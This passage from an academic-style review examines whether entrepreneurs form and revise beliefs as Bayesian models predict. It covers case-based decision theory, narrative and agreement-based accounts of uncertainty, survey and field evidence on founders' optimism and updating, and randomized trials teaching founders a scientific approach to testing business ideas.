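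Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992), in an earlier version of the theory with the same title, point out that it assumes neither probabilities nor states of the world. The founder needs only a memory of past cases, a value for each result and a measure of how similar each case is to her current problem. An incomplete state space doesn't stop her, because she doesn't have to list the possible states. The free rival software can still ruin her plan, but she can decide without having thought of it.

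Her choice depends on where she sets the zero point on her scale of values. In *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (1997), Gilboa and Schmeidler call this point the aspiration level, a result that makes her neither happy nor sad. If she becomes more ambitious and raises this level by one, she must subtract one from the value of every past result. Direct sales then score 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.2 and using a supplier scores zero, so she switches to the supplier even though her memories are the same.

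In Gilboa and Schmeidler's original theory, every action a founder has never tried scores zero. If she is dissatisfied with everything she has tried, she will do something new, but the theory gives her no basis for choosing between new actions. Gilboa and Schmeidler consider this implausible. A woman buying a house would surely prefer, or avoid, a neighbourhood she used to live in, even if she had never owned the house itself. They therefore extended the theory so that results from one action also count towards similar ones. A developer who has sold software to opticians can then use what she learned when she considers renting it to dentists.

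The extension makes similarity even more important. If the founder had given the opticians a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0.8, direct sales would score 0.5, and she would use a supplier. Changing the similarity can change her decision as easily as changing the prior can in the Bayesian model.

Gilboa and Schmeidler show that an observer can derive similarities from the choices a person would make if her past results had been different. For example, suppose the founder says she would be indifferent between direct sales and a supplier if the result with gyms had been −2 instead of −1. If we already know the other similarities, the gyms' similarity must be 0.5, because 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.6. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002) extend the method to derive values and similarities together. Like Savage's method of deriving probabilities, this approach helps only if the founder already knows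 what she would choose.

Similarity can also be estimated from data. *Empirical Similarity* (2006) develops statistical methods for this, because the theory's axioms don't determine the similarity function. With records of many start-ups, a researcher could test whether customer type or price better predicts which ventures turn out alike. But Knight's manufacturer faced uncertainty because there were too few similar cases to count. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) also ask where the similarity function would come from, in a model where people use similar cases to estimate probabilities.

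Judging by their model, case-based reasoning and Bayes' rule can work together. If the founder remembers one success with a similarity of 0.8 and one failure with a similarity of 0.5, the similarity-weighted rate of success is 0.8 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.62. She could use this as a prior and update it after a pilot. This prior is a rough guess based on two cases, but she can explain where it came from, which Savage's postulates don't require.

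Case-based decision theory has some experimental support. In *Making case-based decision theory directly observable*, Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues (2017) measured how people used past cases to choose real estate investments. Their results confirmed the theory's predictions, except that people didn't always treat the cases in memory as separate. If the importance of one case depends on which others a founder remembers, she can't simply add up the scores.

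In case-based decision theory, a founder learns by adding cases to her memory and adjusting her aspirations. *Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) proves that a realistic and ambitious decision maker will learn to maximise expected utility if she faces the same problem often enough. A shopkeeper who sets prices every week might learn this way, but most founders make too few comparable decisions. The theory also doesn't explain why some cases come to mind and others don't. Åstebro and colleagues note that people may rely too much on recent or striking cases, and that a remembered case may be imaginary. A founder who has just read about a billion-dollar software company may therefore choose very differently from one whose neighbour has just gone bankrupt.

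### Imagination and narrative

Bhidé (2025), in *Uncertainty and Enterprise*, gives imagination a larger role. He defines uncertainty as doubt caused by knowing that information is missing. A founder knows that she has no sales figures for a product she hasn't launched, so she fills the gap with her experience and background beliefs. Other people fill it differently and may honestly disagree with her, even after sharing everything they know.

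Bhidé uses the example of Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, who found bacteria in the stomachs of patients with ulcers and concluded that the bacteria probably caused the disease. Sceptics thought the bacteria infected people who already had ulcers. The two sides could disagree without either being dishonest or careless, because they interpreted the finding using different beliefs about what causes ulcers.

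A Bayesian who allows differing priors can also explain such a disagreement, so it doesn't count against Bayesian entrepreneurship. Bhidé's more distinctive claim is that people resolve disagreements about new ventures more as they would in a murder trial than in a drug trial. Whether a drug helps most patients is a question about a distribution, so thousands of similar observations are more convincing than a few. Whether a suspect committed a murder is a question about a single case. A fingerprint, a DNA sample and a witness may then be more convincing than many copies of the same fingerprint, and lawyers must connect them in a plausible story.

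A founder must describe an imagined future and a believable way of getting there. She uses analogies, demonstrations and detailed spreadsheets, even though everyone knows she made up many of the numbers. Bhidé doesn't regard this as deception, because a careful spreadsheet can show that she knows how many calls a salesperson can make in a day and has thought about how the parts of the business fit together.

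However, extra details can make a story more convincing while making it less likely to be true. The claim that clinics will buy the software because a new law punishes missed appointments can't be more probable than the claim that they will buy it at all. A Bayesian investor should instead treat the spreadsheet as evidence about the founder. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that she knows her trade, and that 90% of founders who know their trade could produce such a spreadsheet but only 30% of other founders could, then seeing it should raise his probability that she knows her trade to 75%. Bhidé explains well why founders tell detailed stories, but a backer still needs a way to judge whether those stories are true.

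Routines are a workable alternative when a decision maker can't estimate both the cost and the value of gathering more evidence. Criminal trials have rules for what evidence the jury may hear and how strong it must be. Investors also have standards for what a founder must show them, how closely they examine it and when they stop asking for more. For example, a fund might require two successful pilots before it invests. A Bayesian could instead compare the cost of each further pilot with its value, but only if she could estimate both.

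Bhidé uses these standards to explain why different ventures get money from different sources. Large corporations demand extensive evidence and many approvals, which help them coordinate complicated projects but make small ones unattractive. If a review costs €200,000, a project that might earn €100,000 isn't worth reviewing. Founders who use their own money can skip the review and act quickly on a hunch. Wealthy individual investors and venture capital funds back ventures of intermediate size, complexity and uncertainty.

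This plausibly explains an observable pattern. But Bhidé himself says his theory offers no statistically testable propositions, and he deliberately leaves out unknown unknowns. Routines also reflect what went wrong in the past, so a fund may reject a good venture just because the venture can't provide the usual kind of evidence.

### Agreement under uncertainty

Foss, Klein and Murtinu (2026), in *Entrepreneurial Stakeholder Enrollment*, also study how founders win over backers. They argue that founders and backers often hold different beliefs about what could happen and how likely it is, which they call intersubjective uncertainty. It depends on a project's novelty and its opacity, meaning how hard it is for an outsider to see how the project would produce its results.

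Novelty and opacity can occur separately. Renting out an air bed to strangers was a novel idea, but anyone could see how it would make money. A company that trades electricity may be in a familiar business but use methods that few investors can follow. Klein writes in *Entrepreneurship as Agreement Under Uncertainty* that ordinary loans or shares often suffice when a project is familiar and transparent. Otherwise, the founder may have to spend a long time persuading investors, or start with her own money because nobody else understands her proposal.

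Edison made his electric lighting system seem less novel. Foss recounts that Edison ran the first wires through existing gas lines, put lamps in converted gas fittings and charged customers by meter, as the gas companies did. People who knew nothing about electricity could think of it as another way to light their homes.

Founders can also deal with one source of doubt at a time. *Entrepreneurial Judgment, Uncertainty, and Resource Mobilization* (Foss, Klein and Murtinu, 2025) describes two ways to do this, one based on discovering an opportunity and the other closer to effectuation. Klein suggests that a founder may explain the product first and leave the means for later, or start with familiar resources if the product is hard to grasp. For example, the developer could first show an investor her working reminder program, then explain how it might become a platform for running clinics.

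The Bayesian model with differing priors explains some of the same disagreements more simply. In the pilot example, the founder and the investor disagreed about how likely strong demand was, but they agreed on what strong demand meant and how to interpret a pilot, so two successes were enough to persuade the investor. Tarko, in *Can Probability Theory Deal with Entrepreneurship?*, sees common ground between Austrian economists and many Bayesians, who both reject the assumption that everyone shares the same knowledge.

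Opacity can make evidence useless. If the investor doesn't understand how the pilot is related to demand, he may think it has a 50% chance of succeeding whether demand is strong or weak. His probability of strong demand will then stay the same after any number of successes. A Bayesian can represent this as a disagreement about what the evidence means, but more pilots won't resolve it. The founder has to explain why clinics that pay for a reminder program are likely to pay for a larger system.

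Novelty may cause a deeper problem, because the investor may not have considered the possibilities the founder sees. If he thinks she is selling a calendar, he has no probability for her becoming the main supplier of software to clinics. Until he understands that possibility, they can't write a contract that pays him more if it happens. Differing priors alone don't create this obstacle, because two people with very different probabilities can still sign a contract that depends on demand if they agree on how to measure it.

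Foss, Klein and Murtinu say that founders and funders must agree on some things before they can gain from trading. How much they must agree on depends on the deal. A bank that lends €1 million against the founder's house needs to agree with her about the value of the house, but hardly about her company. A backer who will be repaid only from the company's profits has to understand much more about the company.

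Klein goes further and suggests defining Knightian uncertainty by disagreement. On this definition, people face risk if they can agree on the possible futures and their probabilities, and uncertainty if they can't. That would make uncertainty easier to observe, but it gives odd results. Two investors who shared a mistaken forecast would face only risk, while two gamblers who disagreed about a fair roulette wheel would face Knightian uncertainty. Disagreement is better treated as a possible consequence of Knightian uncertainty than as its definition.

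Researchers could try to separate differing priors from intersubjective uncertainty by asking investors to list what might happen to a venture before they estimate any probabilities. If investors list the same possibilities as the founder but assign them different probabilities, differing priors are enough to explain the disagreement. If investors add possibilities after hearing the founder's explanation, she has changed what they think could happen to the venture as well as their estimate of its chances.

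## Do entrepreneurs form and revise beliefs as the Bayesian model says?

Economists who use the Bayesian model to explain founders' decisions, and not just to advise them, need evidence about real founders. Researchers have tested three claims. The first is that founders' beliefs are well calibrated, so that ventures they give a 70% chance of success succeed about 70% of the time. The model doesn't strictly require this, because a founder can start from any prior, but calibration matters a great deal for whether she makes money. The second claim is that founders revise their beliefs by the right amount in response to new evidence. The third is that a founder's attitude to ambiguity has no effect of its own on her decision, which depends only on her probabilities and how much she values each outcome.

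### How likely do founders think they are to succeed?

Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, most of them by starting a firm. They asked each owner for the odds, from 0 to 10 out of 10, that their own business would succeed. A third chose 10, and the average was 8.1. When asked about "any business like yours", only 11% chose 10, and the average was 5.9. Earlier studies suggested that fewer than half of new businesses last five years under the same owner.

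Cooper and colleagues also tried to predict the owners' answers from nine characteristics that researchers had linked to success, such as education, start-up capital and the number of partners. Together these explained only 1% of the variation. Badly prepared owners were about as optimistic as well-prepared ones. This is harder to reconcile with the Bayesian model than high average optimism, because a Bayesian founder should take her own advantages and disadvantages into account.

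The survey has some weaknesses as evidence about why people start companies. Half the owners had already been in business for a year or more, and people tend to talk up an option once they have chosen it. The question also didn't define success, so we can't compare the answers directly with survival rates.

The survey also covered only people who had gone ahead. Suppose ten people are considering the €1 million venture, which breaks even at a 25% chance of strong demand, and the true chance is 20%. Five estimate that chance at 10% and five at 30%, so their average estimate is correct. Only the five who estimated 30% invest, so a survey of founders would cover only people who were too optimistic.

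If an owner who gives herself 10 chances out of 10 means it literally, she can never learn from bad news, because Bayes' rule leaves a probability of one unchanged. But the scale had only 11 points, and someone who believed her chance was 95% might also have chosen 10. If she ran the pilot from the earlier example, four failures in a row would lower her probability from 0.95 to 0.11. We can't tell from the survey how many of the owners who chose 10 were certain and how many were rounding up.

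### Calibration and base rates

A researcher who knows the outcomes can check whether forecasts are well calibrated by grouping them by stated probability and calculating how often the event occurred in each group. Plotting this frequency against the stated probability gives a calibration curve. The curve follows the diagonal if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, lies below it if her forecasts are too high, and is flatter than the diagonal if they are too extreme. The table illustrates each case with invented frequencies.

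| Forecast | Perfectly calibrated | Too high | Too extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 65% | 70% |

Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, drew such curves for experts at the Canadian Innovation Centre, who advised inventors on whether to develop their ideas. An analyst rated each idea on 37 criteria, compared it with a few similar ones from the centre's files and gave it a grade from A (develop it) to E (stop). Researchers later asked the inventors whether they had ever sold the product.

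| Grade | Number of ideas | Share that reached the market |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 71% |
| B | 38 | 24% |
| C | 82 | 20% |
| D | 341 | 4% |
| E | 70 | 1% |

The experts were good at ranking ideas. But someone who ranks ideas well can still misjudge how likely each one is to succeed, especially if she neglects the base rate, which is the share of similar cases that succeed. Here, 60 of the 559 ideas succeeded, a base rate of 11%.

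The experts gave an A, B or C to 75% of the ideas that later reached the market and to 21% of those that didn't. Someone who started from even odds and learned that an idea had one of these grades would put its chance of success at 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.21), or 78%. But 45 of the 148 ideas with these grades, or 30%, reached the market. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people often ignore the overall success rate in this way because they concentrate on the details of the case in front of them.

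The experts never stated probabilities, so Åstebro and Koehler built a statistical model that predicted from the ratings whether an idea would get an A, B or C, and treated its output as the experts' forecast. These forecasts were both too high and too extreme. Åstebro and Koehler then compared 201 ideas whose demand or development was especially uncertain with the other 358. The calibration curve was flatter for the uncertain ideas. The experts had made less extreme forecasts for them, but had not moderated them enough.

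The evidence that the forecasts were too high is weak. The model estimates how likely the experts were to recommend an idea, which can differ from how likely they thought it was to reach the market. A grade of C meant that an idea was suitable for a limited, part-time effort, which an analyst might sensibly recommend for an idea with a 20% chance of reaching the market. Before seeing any figures, the senior analyst said that the centre expected "less than 10%" of ideas to succeed, which is very close to the truth. The comparison between more and less uncertain ideas is more persuasive, because Åstebro and Koehler converted grades into probabilities in the same way for both. It suggests that people may be most overextreme where Knight thought judgment mattered most, though the people studied were advisers, not founders.

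Lack of feedback may be part of the reason. Åstebro and colleagues contrast these experts with American weather forecasters, whose stated chances of rain closely match how often it rains. A weather forecaster makes many similar forecasts and learns the next day whether it rained. The centre learned what had become of an invention mostly when somebody spotted it in a newspaper. A founder may wait years to learn how a single company turns out.

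### Do founders respond to bad news?

Howell (2017), in *Learning from Feedback*, studied 4,328 new ventures in 87 American competitions in which founders present their plans to judges. In 34 of the competitions, founders received their rank in a private email. In the other 53, they learned only whether they had won or lost. Howell knew the ranks in both kinds of competition, so she could compare founders who were told they ranked low with founders who ranked equally low but weren't told.

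Low-ranked losers are more likely to quit even if nobody tells them their rank, because their ventures tend to be worse. Howell therefore compared the survival gap between the upper and lower halves of the losers with and without feedback. Without feedback, ventures in the lower half were 6.2 percentage points less likely to survive. With feedback, the gap was 8.6 points wider, which Howell attributes to the bad news. About 66% of the ventures failed to survive, so 8.6 points amounts to an increase in abandonment of about 13%. The version published in 2021 also gives 13%, though an earlier draft gave 26%. Most of the effect appeared within six months.

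Howell didn't assign the feedback at random, so competitions that told founders their ranks might have attracted different founders from those that didn't. But these competitions didn't advertise that they gave ranks, so founders were unlikely to have chosen them for it. The Cleantech Open gave ranks only in 2011. Bad news that year reduced survival by 11 to 13 percentage points compared with other years, which supports the main result.

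Some details fit the Bayesian model. Founders responded much more strongly when there were more judges, and an average of many opinions is usually more reliable than an average of a few. They responded less if they had already raised outside money, perhaps because they had more evidence of their own. Low ranks for the business model, finances, market or team made them more likely to quit, but low ranks for the product or technology did not. Founders probably know more about their technology than judges who have watched a short presentation.

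Howell says other explanations are possible. For example, a founder who has raised money may carry on because she is attached to the company or has more to lose by closing it. Founders of hardware companies responded less than founders of software companies, and they may have good reason to wait, since they can't easily recover money spent on equipment. Howell also cites a study by Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza in which inventors failed to respond to negative feedback.

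Howell's results count strongly against the idea that founders are generally too overconfident to learn. They don't show whether founders revise their beliefs by the right amount, because Howell observed whether founders quit but not what they believed. Suppose two founders of the €1 million venture start with probabilities of success of 0.40 and 0.60, and the pilot fails. By Bayes' rule, they should move to 0.16 and 0.30. The first quits and the second carries on, although both have updated correctly. A third founder also starts at 0.40 but moves only three quarters of the way to 0.16, ending at 0.22. She quits too, so an observer who sees only her decision can't tell that she updated too little.

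### How much weight do founders give to new information?

Parker (2006), in *Learning about the unknown*, tried to measure the size of the revision. Parker modelled people who receive noisy signals from the market about how productive their work is, and estimated the model with data on more than 700 self-employed Britons interviewed in 1999 and 2000. In a simple version of such a model, people learn like this:

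new estimate = old estimate + k × (signal − old estimate)

where k is the adjustment rate. Parker found an adjustment rate of 21% for younger entrepreneurs and 14% for older ones. For example, if someone expected her work to bring in €50,000 and the latest figure suggests €30,000, she would lower her estimate to €45,800 at the younger group's rate and to €47,200 at the older group's rate.

People who give this much weight to their old beliefs seem stubborn, but they may be right to do so. If beliefs and signals both follow a bell curve, the correct rate under Bayes' rule is

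k = variance of the prior ÷ (variance of the prior + variance of the noise in the signal)

A rate of 21% is therefore correct if the noise variance is about 3.8 times the prior variance, and 14% if it is about 6.1 times. Neither rate is unreasonable, because one good or bad year may be weak evidence about a business. To show that entrepreneurs learn too slowly, a researcher would also need to know how reliable the entrepreneurs' information was and how sure they were before receiving it.

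The difference between age groups fits the Bayesian model fairly well, since people who have already seen a lot of evidence should react less to new evidence. But Parker found no significant difference between experienced and less experienced entrepreneurs. If older people adjusted less because they had learned more about running a business, we might expect experience to matter too.

In *Learning from Errors in Entrepreneurship*, Hebert (2021) used representative survey data on French entrepreneurs to compare their forecasts with what happened and see how they changed their next forecasts. Of these entrepreneurs, 21% were too optimistic about how their business would develop and whether they would hire, while 36% were too pessimistic. Optimists then revised their forecasts downwards and pessimists upwards, and each entrepreneur became less likely to make errors over time.

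The two studies measured different expectations, so the large number of pessimists need not contradict the American survey. An owner can be sure her company will survive and still underestimate how many people she will hire.

Hebert also found that optimists tended to remain optimists and pessimists to remain pessimists. If founders were well calibrated, their past errors would not predict the direction of their next one. So the entrepreneurs seem to have revised their beliefs in the right direction without fully correcting their bias. They may have updated too little, or they may have started with priors too firm for a few years of evidence to overcome.

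### Do attitudes to ambiguity matter?

Choices between Ellsberg's urns suggest that many people prefer known odds to unknown ones. Some researchers have used similar bets to test whether entrepreneurs differ from other people in this preference.

Holm, Opper and Nee (2013), in *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty*, compared choices made for real rewards by 700 chief executives from the Yangzi delta in China and a control group of 200 people. The executives were more willing to take chances that depended on other people, whether by competing with them or trusting them, but did not differ from the control group in their attitudes to risk or ambiguity.

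This is evidence against Bewley's suggestion that innovators have unusually low uncertainty aversion, at least if people's attitudes to ambiguity in urn bets carry over to business. It doesn't show that entrepreneurs are Bayesians, because if the control group disliked ambiguity, the executives disliked it about equally, and subjective expected utility doesn't allow for that dislike.

The choice of control group also matters. Chief executives may differ from the local population because they manage people, not because they are entrepreneurs. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2016), another large experiment with real rewards, separates these explanations better by comparing entrepreneurs in a Western country with both managers and employees.

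A founder may dislike betting on an urn with unknown contents and still be happy to bet on her own ability. Åstebro and colleagues describe the source method, an experimental technique that measures how people weigh chances from different sources of uncertainty. Gutierrez, Åstebro and Obloj used it in 2020 to study markets that attract too many entrants, where payoffs are uncertain and success depends on skill. They found that people's attitudes to uncertainty helped explain entry even after accounting for their beliefs. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that only beliefs and payoffs matter.

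In 2006, Wu and Knott found a similar pattern, in which entrepreneurs seemed to seek risk when they were uncertain about their own ability. They attributed it to overconfidence, which is a matter of belief, whereas another group of researchers attributed this kind of behaviour partly to attitudes.

### Four reasons to make the same investment

As with Zappos, several explanations fit a founder's decision to go ahead. Economists call this an identification problem. In the table, four founders all invest in the €1 million venture.

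| Founder | Her probability of strong demand | Why she invests | Lotteries she finds as good as a bet on strong and on weak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.40 | She expects to make €0.6 million | 40% and 60% |
| Ambiguity lover | Anything from 0.10 to 0.40 | She judges each bet by the best probability in her range | 40% and 90% |
| Long-shot lover | 0.20 | She treats a 20% chance of a big prize as if it were 30% | 20% and 80% |
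| Competitor | 0.20 | She expects to lose €0.2 million but would give up €0.3 million for the thrill of competing | 20% and 80% |

Inferring a probability of at least 0.25 from the decision to invest would be right only for the optimist.

Some evidence supports each of the other explanations. Åstebro and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Laferrière, Staubli and Thöni in which the tendency to overweight small probabilities partly explained why too many people entered winner-take-all markets. Åstebro and colleagues also report that the Chinese executives did not consistently overestimate how well they would perform, so a taste for competition may be a better explanation than overconfidence for their willingness to compete.

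The last column of the table suggests how researchers could tell the founders apart. They could offer each founder a prize if demand is strong, and find the lottery with known odds that she likes equally well. For both the optimist and the ambiguity lover, this would be a 40% lottery. The researchers could then repeat this with a prize for weak demand. The optimist's two figures would add up to 100%, as they should if she has a single probability for each event. The ambiguity lover's would add up to 130%. For someone who judged each bet by the worst probability in the same range, the figures would be 10% and 60%, which add up to 70%.

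The long-shot lover and the competitor give the same answers to these questions, so the researchers would need other choices to separate them. They could ask how much each founder would accept instead of a 20% chance of winning €100. If neither minds ordinary risk, the competitor would accept €20, while the long-shot lover would want €30. They could also offer a venture with the same chances and payoffs but no rivals, which would put off only the competitor. Ideally, they would ask these questions before the founders had committed any money, then see which answers best predicted who went ahead. Real founders may have several of these motives at once, so the researchers would have to estimate how much each one mattered.

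### What evidence would count against the model?

Miscalibration alone can't refute a model that allows any prior. Suppose a founder gives strong demand a probability of 0.90 when only 30% of ventures like hers find it, and Bayes' rule lowers her probability to 0.72 after a failed pilot. She is still much too optimistic, even though she updated correctly. Bayesian entrepreneurship predicts that founders will be more optimistic about their ideas than other people are, so if other people are right on average, founders will be too optimistic on average.

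Miscalibration does count against the stronger assumption, common in economics, that people's beliefs match the true frequencies. It also makes the model less useful as advice. Åstebro and colleagues cite research by De Meza and others in which optimism lowered entrepreneurs' earnings because it led more people to make the mistake of starting a business.

Optimism that persisted despite a lot of evidence would be a bigger problem for the Bayesian model, because a Bayesian's beliefs should eventually approach the truth unless those beliefs ruled it out from the start. Cooper and colleagues found that owners who had been in business for 16 months or more were just as optimistic as those who had just started. But they compared different owners at one time, so the result may not reflect a failure to learn. Bad results may have made many owners less hopeful while the least hopeful closed their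 businesses and dropped out of the sample, leaving the average unchanged.

The most direct test is to ask the same founder for her probabilities more than once. Before the pilot, she might give strong demand a probability of 0.40, and say that the pilot has a 0.8 chance of success if demand is strong and a 0.3 chance if it is weak. If the pilot succeeds, her probability of strong demand should rise to 0.64. If she reports 0.52, she has moved only half as far as Bayes' rule implies, and her prior cannot explain the gap because she has already stated it. Researchers have to collect all three figures before she sees the result. Otherwise, a founder whose pilot fails can decide afterwards that it was never a good test, and almost any belief will be consistent with Bayes' rule.

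## Does teaching entrepreneurs to theorise, test and update improve their results?

Founders who test their ideas carefully may do well for other reasons, such as experience or money. Researchers can test whether the method itself helps by teaching it to randomly chosen founders and comparing them with founders who took a different course. A group centred on Bocconi University in Milan has run such trials since 2016. Novelli, a member of the group, says they have included about 4,000 entrepreneurs in ten cities.

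### The course

The group teaches the scientific approach, in which a founder states a theory of value, derives hypotheses, tests them, and evaluates the results to decide whether to keep, revise or drop the theory.

INSEAD Knowledge describes MiMoto, an Italian company that rents out electric mopeds. Its founders theorised that their main customers would be students rushing between classes, so they put mopeds near a campus. They found that people of all ages used them, especially professionals whose journeys were hard to predict. The founders then theorised instead that their best customers would be young professionals, such as lawyers on their way to clients.

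Novelli reads these four steps as Bayesian learning. Suppose MiMoto's founders had given their student theory a probability of 0.7, and thought that an even spread of ages had a chance of 0.2 if the theory was right and 0.8 if it was wrong. By Bayes' rule, finding an even spread should lower their probability to 0.14 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.37. This calculation describes why they lost confidence in students, but not how they came to think of lawyers.

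The control group also takes a course. In the first four trials, founders in both groups learned to use standard planning tools, interviews, surveys and experiments, and got feedback on their own businesses. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which helped to fund the trials, about 80% of the content was the same, including the value of experiments and the possibility of changing direction.

The groups differed in how they learned to use the tools. Both learned to fill in the business model canvas, for example, which is a one-page chart of a company's customers, costs, partners and so on. The control group used it to get an overview of the business. The other founders also had to explain why the parts would create value together and write down hypotheses they could test. One of these founders, who sold electronics and took part in the London trial, theorised that customers know little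 about technology and only want their problem solved. He advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and they sold much better than the cards he advertised as products.

The trials therefore compare two ways of using the same tools. They can't show whether either course is better than no course, and a small difference between the groups wouldn't mean that testing is useless, because the control group learned to test too.

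### Closures and revenue

*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) reports the first trial, in which 116 Italian start-ups received ten training sessions and researchers collected data 16 times over about a year. The start-ups that learned the scientific approach performed better than the others and switched to a different idea more often, but they were no less likely to drop out.

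Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, added three trials, for a total of 759 firms. They followed most firms for up to 16 months, but the London firms for only nine. The table shows how firms that learned the scientific approach differed from the control group. The p-value in brackets is the chance of a difference at least this large if the training had no effect.

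| Trial | Firms | Difference in closures | Difference in average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points (0.65) | +€10,799 (0.13) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points (0.04) | +€1,517 (0.14) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points (0.08) | +€3,254 (0.03) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points (0.04) | +€12,228 (0.16) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points (0.001) | +€6,999 (0.03) |

The result for closures is solid. The difference of 9.8 percentage points is large, given that about a third of all the firms closed, and it has the same sign in every trial. Trained founders also closed their firms about 2.7 weeks earlier on average.

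The revenue result is much more fragile, because many firms earned nothing and a few earned a great deal. The most successful firm took in almost €1.5 million, which in a group of about 380 firms raised the average by about €3,900, more than half of the difference between the groups. The standard deviation was about €83,000, so a simple comparison of the two groups has a standard error of about €6,000, and a difference of €7,000 could easily be due to chance. Camuffo and colleagues got a lower p-value by adjusting for trials and instructors and estimating the error from differences between teaching groups, a method that can make results look too certain if there are few teaching groups. For closures, the simple comparison gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so that result doesn't depend on the method.

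Novelli also reports that the top 5% of trained firms earned on average €492,000 more than control firms, counting only firms that stayed open. Such comparisons are hard to interpret when the training makes firms close. Suppose each group has ten firms, five earning €20,000 and five earning nothing. If three trained founders whose firms earn nothing decide to close, average revenue among the trained firms still open rises from €10,000 to about €14,300, even though no firm earns more. The €6,999 in the table avoids this problem because it covers all 759 firms.

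But revenue also doesn't measure one of the main benefits of closing a bad venture, the money and time saved. In the earlier €1 million venture, a founder who quits after a failed pilot earns no revenue but is still better off than one who continues with the same chance of success.

In the first trial, trained founders changed direction more often than the control group, but across all four trials the two groups made about the same number of radical changes to their product or customers. Trained founders were, however, 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one such change and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that a founder with a theory can rank her ideas in advance, so she tries the best alternative instead of continuing to search at random. This is plausible, but they developed the explanation after seeing the results, so it needs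 to be tested in a new trial.

### Which founders gain?

In 2024, Novelli and Chiara Spina analysed the 261 London firms separately and found no average effect on revenue. Their estimate was slightly negative, whereas the table lists a gain of €12,228 for the same trial. Neither figure is statistically significant, and they differ partly because Novelli and Spina used the logarithm of revenue, which gives less weight to the biggest firms. For example, if two control firms each earn €10,000 and two trained firms earn €1,000 and €40,000, the trained firms have the higher average revenue but the lower average logarithm. The better measure depends on whether we care about total sales or a typical founder.

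The effect also depended on how developed the business was when the course began. Novelli reports that trained firms at an average stage of development earned 13% less than the control group by the end of the programme, while those one standard deviation more developed earned 38% more. If the effect on log revenue changes linearly with development, trained firms one standard deviation less developed than average would have earned about 45% less.

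Novelli explains that early-stage founders questioned basic choices and delayed acting on them, whereas more established founders used the method to improve a business they had already settled on. The early-stage founders may have benefited later from the delay, but nine months was too short to find out. For now, the evidence is weakest for founders with little more than an idea, even though the method is meant to help people choose ideas.

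### Did they close the right ventures?

More closures are good only if founders close ventures that would have failed. Coali, Gambardella and Novelli studied this in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, using data on 382 entrepreneurs from the second Milan trial and the Turin trial. As Novelli recounts, they looked at founders' estimates of their projects' value in the months before closure. Many founders closed without first lowering their estimates much. Trained founders lowered theirs earlier, and their estimates better predicted whether they would close.

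The trained founders might have become too critical. If so, we would expect them to have abandoned better projects than the control group did. Coali and colleagues checked this using experts' ratings from before the course and whether each project had raised outside money. The projects that trained founders abandoned were not significantly better on either measure. This is reassuring, but the test could miss good ideas that experts and investors also failed to recognise, and those are the ideas that matter most in Bayesian entrepreneurship.

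The difference in closures later disappeared. By 2023, 75.8% of trained founders and 81.8% of the control group had closed their projects, a gap that could be due to chance. So the training seems to have made founders close sooner rather than more often. Trained founders had also started more new projects after closing, an average of 0.81 each, compared with 0.48 in the control group. Founders who closed early may have used the time they saved to try something else, though Novelli says researchers still need to test this.

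### Is it the theory or the testing?

The first four trials taught theories, hypotheses and disciplined testing together, so they can't show which part mattered. Later trials compared a course on theory and testing with a course on testing alone.

Agarwal and colleagues ran one of these trials in Tanzania in 2021 with 151 entrepreneurs, most of them in farming-related businesses. One group learned to develop a theory of value and then test it, and another learned to experiment rapidly. Camuffo and colleagues report in a 2026 commentary that businesses in the two groups closed about equally often. The founders taught to theorise made $1,494 more profit (p = 0.008) and $1,548 more revenue, although the difference in revenue could be due to chance (p = 0.148).

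They were also 21 percentage points more likely to change both the core of the business and its daily operations, and 13 percentage points less likely to change only the core, though the evidence for both differences is fairly weak (p-values of 0.08 and 0.07). A farmer who switches from selling tomatoes at a market to selling sauce to hotels, for example, also needs jars, a kitchen and regular deliveries. A founder who has written down how the parts of her business depend on one another may be more likely to notice such needs than one who tests each part separately.

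In *Causal Reasoning and Performance*, Camuffo, Gambardella and Jannace combined eight trials with 1,556 start-ups in eight countries. Some founders learned to theorise and test, some learned only to test, and some were in a control group. Over the whole period, sales grew 1.7 times as much for founders who learned both as for those who learned only to test. Learning only to test had no significant benefit in the short term.

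These results need not count against a Bayesian account. Bayes' rule describes how to learn from evidence and takes the theory as given, but a Bayesian can still explain why testing without a theory is worth little. The earlier pilot was worth up to €0.18 million to a founder with a prior of 0.40, because it was much more likely to succeed if demand was strong (0.8) than if it was weak (0.3). Suppose a founder with the same prior but no theory runs a vaguer pilot, which has a 0.6 chance of success if demand is strong and 0.5 if it is weak. A success raises her probability of strong demand to 0.44 and a failure lowers it to 0.35. Both are above the break-even point of 0.25, so she invests either way and the pilot is worth nothing.

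A theory can help a founder design a test whose result depends heavily on the answer to the question she cares about, and the Bayesian model explains this benefit well. A theory may also help her think of a customer or product that wasn't on her list, which Bayes' rule can't do. The trials don't measure these two benefits separately. If most of the gain comes from new ideas, teaching founders to update correctly would do little for them, and the Bayesian model would leave most of the method's benefit unexplained.

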